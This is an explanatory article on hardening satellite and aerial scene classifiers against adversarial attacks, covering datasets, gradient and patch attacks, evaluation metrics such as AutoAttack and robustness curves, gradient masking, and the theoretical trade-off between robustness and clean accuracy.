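# Hardening Satellite and Aerial Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attack While Keeping Their Accuracy

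## Overhead image classifiers and the attacks on them

An overhead image classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list, such as "airport", "forest" or "dense residential", to an image of the ground taken from a satellite, aircraft or drone. Specialists call this task remote sensing scene classification. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) lists urban planning and damage assessment after disasters among the task's uses. The main reason to automate the task is the volume of images. *EuroSAT* (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017) reports that Europe's two Sentinel-2 satellites alone deliver about 1.6 terabytes of compressed images a day.

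Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. On several standard test collections, they label well over 90% of ordinary images correctly. But an attacker can often cause a wrong label by making a small, calculated change to the image, or by placing something on the ground being photographed. Hardening a classifier means changing its training, or the processing around it, so that such attacks fail more often. The usual method is to train the network on attacked images, which tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary ones.

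### From image tile to label

A satellite image usually covers too much ground for one label, so the operator cuts it into tiles. Each tile enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for every pixel in every colour band. The last layer of the network computes a score for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. A tile showing a river might get 0.90 for "river", 0.07 for "highway" and 0.03 for all other classes combined. An attack succeeds if it gives another class the largest number, however small the margin.

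Two related tasks are easy to confuse with labelling a whole tile. Object detection draws a box round each object, and semantic segmentation labels every pixel. Early methods for classifying aerial images also labelled pixels one by one. *AID* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2016) explains that this worked less well as cameras improved, because a single pixel in a sharp image carries little information about the kind of place it belongs to. Labelling the whole tile avoids that problem, but it makes the label depend on every pixel, including those far from the object that gives the tile its name.

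### The common datasets

Six public datasets recur in research on these classifiers.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Ground distance per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 2,100 | 21 | 256 × 256 | about 0.3 m |
| AID | 10,000 | 30 | 600 × 600 | about 0.5 to 8 m |
| EuroSAT | 27,000 | 10 | 64 × 64 | 10 to 60 m, depending on the band |
| PatternNet | 30,400 | 38 | 256 × 256 | about 0.06 to 4.7 m |
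| RESISC45 | 31,500 | 45 | 256 × 256 | about 0.2 to 30 m |
| Functional Map of the World | 1,047,691 | 63 | varies | about 0.5 m |

Xia and colleagues describe UC Merced and AID, and *PatternNet* (Zhou, Newsam and colleagues, 2017) describes PatternNet and RESISC45. Christie, Fendley and colleagues built the largest of the six datasets, *Functional Map of the World* (2017), with images from 207 countries. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) gives that dataset's nominal pixel size.

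On the smaller sets, clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images a model labels correctly) is already high. Helber and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest. It reached 96.42% on UC Merced, 94.38% on AID and 98.57% on EuroSAT. The UC Merced test set had only 420 images, so a defence that lowers accuracy there by one or two percentage points adds only about four to eight errors. AID has no fixed division into training and test images, and *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) used its own, so accuracies from different papers may refer to different test images.

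Functional Map of the World is much harder. The paper scores models by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Its image-only network scored 0.921 on storage tanks and 0.198 on office buildings, which look like many other buildings from above. The task is partway between detection and classification, since the network receives each image with a box around the object and has to name what the box contains. One of the 63 categories, "false detection", covers boxes that contain none of the other 62.

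### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network mislabel it. An adversarial example is an image deliberately changed in this way. For a classifier $f$, an original image $x$ with true label $y$, and a change $\delta$, an untargeted attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x+\delta)$ is the particular wrong label the attacker wants. The change must stay within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Under the most common rule, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

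The attacker finds the change by turning the training procedure round. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step version called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

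$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, and that number gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the value rises. FGSM keeps only the direction and moves every value by the full budget. Take four values on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 4 levels, and some made-up gradients (for pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

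| Original value | Gradient | Sign | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.80 | + | 124 |
| 64 | −0.30 | − | 60 |
| 200 | −0.02 | − | 196 |
| 255 | +0.50 | + | 255 (already at the maximum) |

The third value moves as far as the first although its gradient is forty times smaller. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the budget times the sum of the gradient sizes for the three values that moved, which is 4/255 × 1.12, or about 0.018. That increase is small, but a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, and FGSM pushes nearly all of them in the harmful direction at once. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays tiny. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly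 cancel out.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With steps of 2 levels and the same budget of 4, the first pixel above would go from 120 to 122, to 124, and then to 126, which the projection returns to 124. The second pixel's gradient might change sign after the first step, so that the pixel goes from 64 to 62 and then back up, a correction FGSM cannot make.

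Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, which were handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects. Because the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated worse cases could still exist.

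Both methods need the gradient, and computing it directly takes access to the network's weights. An attacker with that access makes a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the type of network and the training data. Vassilev uses the same three levels in a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, which also publishes an official taxonomy of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Secrecy gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. An attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the result on the real target. In *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) review experiments in which overhead images built to fool AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow network, also lowered the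 accuracy of deeper networks by varying amounts.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack as a defence, by training a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered images. Its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test.

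Mądry and colleagues put the idea into the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change to a given image that increases the loss most under the current weights. The developer handles the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average loss low even after the attacker has made that change. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, using PGD to produce altered copies of each batch of training images and then adjusting the weights with an ordinary training step to label those copies correctly. Because the network changes at every step, the developer has to run the attack afresh on every batch, which takes far more computation than ordinary training.

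On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attack than to label only clean images.

If the loss is low for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed. The objective does not guarantee this for changes outside $S$, which an attacker can also use.

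### Patch attacks

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be small. A patch attack completely replaces one region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. To design the patch, the attacker pastes it into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and uses gradients to adjust its colours until the network usually outputs the chosen label. The finished patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana, the network's output changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was far less effective.

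Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because only one label counts as correct, even when a photograph contains several things, so the network learns to respond to whatever stands out most. They expected a patch to do less damage to object detectors, which would report a toaster in one corner and still find the other objects. If they are right, classifiers that assign one label to a whole tile of overhead imagery are a natural target. Adversarial training also normally covers only small changes, which don't include patches, so a network hardened this way may have no particular resistance to them.

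### Attacking from the ground

An attacker can alter either the image file, somewhere between the sensor and the classifier, or the scene itself. With access to the file, the attacker can slightly change every pixel, so the small-budget attacks above apply directly. Altering the scene requires no access to any computer but gives much cruder control. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) focused on attackers who alter the scene, in what they believed to be the first study of adversarial examples for visible-light satellite images. They considered subtle changes to a whole scene implausible. The size of the scenes supports this, since a single EuroSAT tile covers 640 by 640 metres, or about 41 hectares. A realistic attacker would alter a few modest areas, in practice using patches.

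Overhead images also differ from street-level photographs in having no fixed "up". An airliner on an apron may point in any direction, and Xia and colleagues note that objects in the same type of scene vary in size as well as orientation. The classifier has to work at every rotation, and so does a patch if its designer cannot predict how the image will be oriented. Brown and colleagues advised readers to keep their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Satellites pass on a regular schedule, which helps the attacker somewhat because the likely viewing angles are known in advance.

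Objects in overhead images are also often small. Zhou and colleagues point to RESISC45 images in which the labeled object, such as a tennis court, occupies a small area near a corner. This gives the classifier little evidence, but an adversarial patch of similar size on the ground would also cover few pixels.

Many sensors record more than red, green and blue. Sentinel-2, for example, has 13 spectral bands, some of them in the infrared. Extra bands give an attacker who can edit the image file more values to change. Xu and colleagues describe the threat as more serious for hyperspectral images, which have very many bands, and show one case where a small perturbation cut a model's accuracy to 35.01%. But extra bands make it harder to attack by altering objects on the ground. Paint that looks right in visible light also reflects infrared in some fixed way, and Czaja and colleagues observe that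 the available materials limit which combinations the attacker can produce.

The two Sentinel-2 satellites image almost all of the Earth's land about every five days, and the Functional Map of the World dataset has up to 41 views of one place. The dataset's baseline method sums the softmax outputs from all views before choosing a label, which raised the average F1 from 0.618 for single views to 0.678. Several good views can therefore outweigh one corrupted view. A patch on the ground has to keep working through changes of season, haze and sun angle.

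Czaja and colleagues tested how well a patch would keep fooling a classifier across such a series. They used 66 sequences from Functional Map of the World, each with at least eight usable views. They kept only images that had little cloud, a high sun and a fairly steep viewing angle, and that the classifier had labelled correctly. They pasted a digital patch into the centre of each scene, using the recorded pixel size to keep its dimensions on the ground constant. The white-box attack targeted one of four labels, "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". They designed each patch using either the first view in the sequence or the first four.

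| Side of patch | Views used in design | Chosen label obtained | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Knowing how the place changes over time helped more than patch size did, since a 30-metre patch designed on four views produced the chosen label more often than a 50-metre patch designed on one. Some of that gain may be artificial, because success was measured over the whole sequence, apparently including the views used in the design. Some of the errors in the right-hand column may also occur simply because a 50-metre square in the middle of a scene hides the building underneath. Czaja and colleagues report no comparison with a plain square of the same size to rule this out.

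These were digital simulations of a physical attack, and field trials with printed patches came later. Even in simulation, the patches were unreliable. One made the classifier label a helipad as an office building in one view but failed in the next, although the two images looked nearly the same. Success also depended heavily on how many pixels the patch filled. Stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks were among the classes that resisted the attack. They tend to be large scenes, in which a 50-metre square fills only a few pixels.

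## Measuring attack reduction against accuracy kept

Czaja and colleagues reported two figures for each patch: the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label and the share that produced any wrong label. Neither is enough to judge a defence, because a classifier can resist attacks without being accurate. A program that labels every tile "forest" gives the same output however an attacker alters the image, but with ten equally common classes it mislabels about 90% of unaltered tiles. An evaluator therefore has to measure both the fall in attack success and the accuracy kept on unaltered images, using the same model and test set.

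### From counts to percentages

Suppose a test set has $N$ images. The model labels $N_c$ of them correctly before the attack and still labels $N_r$ of those correctly under attack. Images that the model gets wrong before the attack also count as wrong under attack, since the attacker can leave them unchanged.

Take an invented test of 1,000 images. A standard model gets 940 right, and 80 under attack. The hardened model gets 910 and 560.

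| Measure | Formula | Standard model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $C = N_c / N$ | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| Robust accuracy | $R = N_r / N$ | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| Untargeted attack success | $S = (N_c - N_r) / N_c$ | 91.5% | 38.5% |

Two more figures compare the models:

$$\text{accuracy cost} = C_{\text{standard}} - C_{\text{hardened}} = 94.0 - 91.0 = 3.0 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{relative fall in attack success} = \frac{S_{\text{standard}} - S_{\text{hardened}}}{S_{\text{standard}}} = \frac{91.5 - 38.5}{91.5} \approx 58\%$$

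The defence cuts the number of successful attacks by 58% but lowers clean accuracy by 3 percentage points. VanillaBench compares this loss of clean accuracy across 186 published robust models. Here it means that errors on clean images rise by half, from 60 to 90 per 1,000. These extra errors occur whether or not anyone attacks, so the defence is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent enough for the errors it prevents to outweigh those it adds.

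The formula for $S$ follows Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, who count untargeted success only over images that the model first labelled correctly. Others count differently. Dividing by all 1,000 images would give success rates of 86% and 35%, and subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would give 92% and 44%. With the last pair, the calculated fall would be 52% instead of 58%, even though the models are the same. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers success rates to robust accuracy because robust accuracy depends partly on a model's clean accuracy, and notes that the two measures add up to 100% only if clean accuracy is perfect. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, address the same problem by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. That ratio is 61.5% for the hardened model here, which equals 100% minus its untargeted success rate.

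Measuring targeted success requires a separate attack and a separate count. Dong and colleagues define it as $T = N_t / N$, where $N_t$ is the number of images that receive the label the attacker chose for them and $N$ is the total number of images. Targeted success and robust accuracy need not sum to 100%, because an attacked image can also receive a third label that is neither correct nor the attacker's choice. If a targeted attack on 1,000 images leaves 560 correct and gives 150 the chosen label, the other 290 have a different wrong label, and the two figures sum to 71%. In Czaja and colleagues' test of 50-metre patches designed on four views, this third group was 14.2% of the total. Papers also often measure robust accuracy under an untargeted attack, so the two figures describe different attacked images.

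Whether to test targeted or untargeted attacks depends on the claim. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that papers proposing defences usually test untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones, while papers proposing attacks usually test targeted ones. But an untargeted attack can succeed trivially, for example by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). The overhead equivalent would be "dense residential" labelled as "medium residential", which may matter much less to the user than an airport labelled as a forest.

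### What the attack costs the attacker

"Attack efficiency" can also mean how little effort an attacker needs, which may be measured by the size of the change to the image, the number of queries (images submitted to the model), or the computing time. A defence can increase this effort without changing the attack's final success rate. For this reason, Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They would call a defence that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after 10, even if accuracy eventually falls to zero with both.

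Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. This seems right for a white-box attacker, who can run the whole attack offline and easily wait the extra time. But a black-box attacker has to query the classifier, and an operator who controls access can limit or monitor those queries. A defence that raises the number needed from hundreds to millions could therefore stop a black-box attacker in practice, though it would do nothing once the weights leaked.

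The size of the change is the most useful of the three measures because it applies whatever the attacker knows. Some attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, with no limit on its size. These attacks should always succeed, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) advises reporting the size of the change they needed instead of their success rate.

### Why one budget misleads

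Most papers on small changes report robust accuracy at a single budget, commonly 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The better of two models at that budget may be the worse one at another. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, compared ordinary adversarial training with their own variant, SIP-AT, which leaves the most informative pixels of each training image unaltered. These are their accuracies for one large network on CIFAR-10, the set of small everyday photographs:

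| Budget (levels) | Standard model | Adversarial training | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.55% | 83.85% | 86.07% |
| 1 | 37.51% | 80.07% | 81.26% |
| 2 | 5.62% | 75.96% | 75.73% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 66.31% | 63.04% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 45.52% | 36.50% |

Ordinary adversarial training is nine points better in the bottom row, but SIP-AT is the better choice when most images are clean or the expected changes are one level. The two are practically tied at two levels.

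Such reversals are common. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that changing the usual attack budget changed the rank of nearly every defence they tested. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures a change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reached a similar conclusion and added that a suitable budget depends on the data. There is therefore no particular reason to assume that a budget chosen for everyday photographs suits satellite tiles.

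The remedy is a curve of accuracy against budget. If $d_i$ is the smallest change that makes the model mislabel image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ for images already wrong, the curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \epsilon}{N}$$

For five images with distances $d_i$ of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 9 levels, accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 2 and 20% at a budget of 4. The curve of accuracy against budget begins at clean accuracy, so one plot shows both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, as well as any point where two models' curves cross. In practice an attack finds only an upper bound on each $d_i$, so the true curve may be lower than the measured one.

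The far end of the curve is a check on the attack. With a budget of 128 levels, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then have an accuracy higher than the most common class's share of the images. If measured accuracy is still above that, the attack isn't working properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image.

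Curves cost a lot of computing, and each covers only one norm, so patch attacks need a separate test.

### How AutoAttack works

The height of the curve also depends on how well the attack searches for damaging changes. An attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) stress in *RobustBench*. RobustBench is a public ranking of hardened image classifiers. Its standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in their 2020 paper *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

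AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so evaluators cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and, at set checkpoints, halves it if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

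This first attack uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax number for the correct class. That loss has a weakness. Suppose the three highest class scores are 10, 7 and 4. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no label, but the softmax number for the top class becomes 1 to within rounding error, and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. So the second attack uses the same search with a different loss, based on a ratio of scores:

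$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss equals −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and a single success on an image counts against the classifier. Attacks with similar average success rates can succeed on different images, so the combination is stronger than the best single attack.

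Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models, at perturbation budgets of about 8/255, show why they wanted a variety of attacks. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
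| Defence A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Defence B | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Defence A had no robustness at this budget, but an evaluator who tried only the first attack would have considered it nearly invulnerable. For 48 of 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Adversarial training held up comparatively well.

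### Defences that hide their gradients

Defence A and k-winners-take-all look strong against some attacks because of gradient masking, where an attacker gets no useful gradient from the model although damaging changes still exist. A simple way to cause this is to round every pixel value to a coarse step before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot move from its starting point. However, a change that does alter a rounded value can still change the label.

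Athalye and colleagues sorted the causes into three types. Operations such as rounding leave the gradient missing or wrong, random processing makes it different each time, and very long computations make it vanish or explode. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

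One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the labels but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes. With adversarial training added, the developers reported 80%, which Athalye and colleagues' attack lowered to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find the damaging changes. For random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws.

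They also listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds damaging changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

Each item on the list describes something that cannot happen if the gradient attack is working properly. But the list is incomplete, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* against treating a clean result as proof.

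The results in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) show mixed signs. The network starts from random internal states and kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Two results are reassuring: more PGD steps steadily lowered its accuracy, and Square Attack did less damage than the white-box attacks. But images built to fool a different network, a ResNet-50, lowered accuracy to 70.6%. This black-box attack did more damage than a white-box one, which is the second sign on the list. The 76.6% figure is therefore best treated as an overestimate of the accuracy the network keeps under attack, and Habibi and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

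### Why each defence needs its own attack

No fixed set of attacks works well against every defense. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes its gradients useless to an attacker. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Square Attack caused most of that drop, so they ran it from 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

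Running Square Attack again was a very simple adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attempt at an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to attack thirteen such defences from leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or had maximised a loss that could rise without changing the predicted label.

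Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the whole system, including any processing before the classifier, and to keep the attack as simple as possible. If an operator denoises each image tile and then combines the outputs from several satellite passes, the attack has to account for both steps. They conclude that evaluators cannot automate this work. Because of the same difficulty, RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop on each image. Many defences that clean an image before classification fall into one of those groups, so a plain AutoAttack score is weak evidence of their robustness.

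### Is AutoAttack too severe?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the benchmark's usual setting of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of attacked images and multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector missed. On CIFAR-10, this adjustment reduced AutoAttack's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two attacks that look for the smallest change that will fool the classifier, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method, still had adjusted rates of 53% and 43%, and the detector did little better against them than guessing. AutoAttack also became easier to detect as image resolution rose.

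People can see the larger changes too. Redgrave and Czajka showed bird photographs to 330 participants, who spotted more than 80% of changes at 8/255 but nearly always missed the smallest ones. The participants had seen examples of what to look for, so an unprompted viewer would presumably do worse. For broad comparisons, a milder test than AutoAttack may be enough. Hesse and colleagues measured 326 models with FGSM and PGD, and report that a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

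Scionis and colleagues argue that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it comes to the worst case, so a defence's high score may only mean that the search was weak. Their own combination of attacks used 4,000 queries per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, and matched or beat it on 12 of 13 defences under the $\ell_2$ norm.

Lorenz and colleagues object mainly to the size of the changes and Scionis and colleagues to the quality of the search, so a curve over budgets, built with strong attacks, would largely satisfy both. The detection result is also weaker than it looks. Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended networks, which a tiny change can fool, but most of AutoAttack's components raise the loss within the budget without minimising the change. Their attacker also did not try to evade the detector, an omission that Tramèr and colleagues criticise. Visibility matters less for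 satellite images than for photographs, because operators use classifiers when nobody has time to look at every tile.

### Sampling error

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of accuracy on all similar images. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A test set made from a tenth of UC Merced has 210 images. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is 0.0224 and the 95% interval is about 4.4 points either way, from 83.6% to 92.4%. A 3-point drop in accuracy could easily be chance in a test this small. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Results for single classes are much less certain, because 210 images spread over 21 classes leave ten each, and one error changes a class's accuracy by ten points.

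The formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model classifies none of 210 attacked images correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true robust accuracy could still be as high as about 1.4%.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because many images are easy or hard for both. In the invented test of 1,000 images, suppose the hardened model gets 50 images wrong that the standard model got right, and gets 20 right that the standard model got wrong. The hardened model's accuracy is then 3 points lower, with an interval of about 1.6 points either way. If the models had been tested on different sets of 1,000 images, the interval would be 2.3 points either way. Papers rarely publish these paired counts, though collecting them takes no extra work.

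Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on only part of the test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%.

These measures don't account for random variation between training runs. Redgrave and Czajka trained every model five times. For one network on a set of bird photographs, robust accuracy at 2 levels averaged 30.18% with a spread of 3.00 points, while sampling error on the 5,794 test images is about 1.2 points. A single training run can therefore give a misleading result even on a large test set.

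### What to report

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough for someone else to test, with the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge all stated. For a hardened overhead classifier, the minimum would be:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Test data | Dataset, division into training and test images, and how many images the attack covered |
| Baseline | A standard model with the same architecture and training images |
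| Clean accuracy | Both models, the accuracy cost in points, and the number of ordinary errors |
| Attacker | White-box, grey-box or black-box; any wrong label or a chosen one; access to the file or only to the scene |
| Budget | Norm and size in pixel levels; for a patch, its side in metres and in pixels |
| Robust accuracy | Both models, as a curve from a budget of zero until the attack always succeeds |
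| Attack success | Both models, the images counted in the denominator, and the relative fall |
| Attacks | Names, steps, restarts and queries, scored by the worst result for each image |
| Adaptive attack | How it accounts for every part of the defended system |
| Masking checks | The result for each of the five signs |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, paired counts for the two models, and the spread over several training runs |

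## Theory: must robustness cost accuracy?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared models of the same or similar architecture and found that hardening lowers accuracy on general photographs by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack. Theorists disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. If it comes from the images themselves, no training method can remove it, and users can only decide how much accuracy to give up. If the cause is too few training images or a flawed training method, more images or a better method should reduce the loss.

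### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task that no classifier can perform both very accurately and robustly. Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and $d+1$ input numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

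The first feature is strong because, with $p = 0.95$, it matches the label 95% of the time. The others are weak because each follows a normal distribution whose mean, $\eta$ or $-\eta$, is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. But averaging many weak features cancels most of the noise. With 10,000 of them and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

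An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift all the weak features against the label, which moves the centre of their average from +0.03 to −0.03. The averaging classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

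$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To see why, consider 1,000 clean examples with $p = 0.95$. The strong feature is wrong in 50 of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten errors. Its robust accuracy is highest if all ten fall among those 50, which means it follows the strong feature in 20% of them. Under attack, the weak features are wrong in every example, while the strong feature is still right in 950. Each of those 950 is indistinguishable from a clean example of the opposite class with a wrong strong feature, so the classifier again follows the strong feature 20% of the time and gets 190 right. In the other 50 examples, both kinds of feature are wrong, so the classifier is wrong too. Robust accuracy is therefore 19%.

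| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

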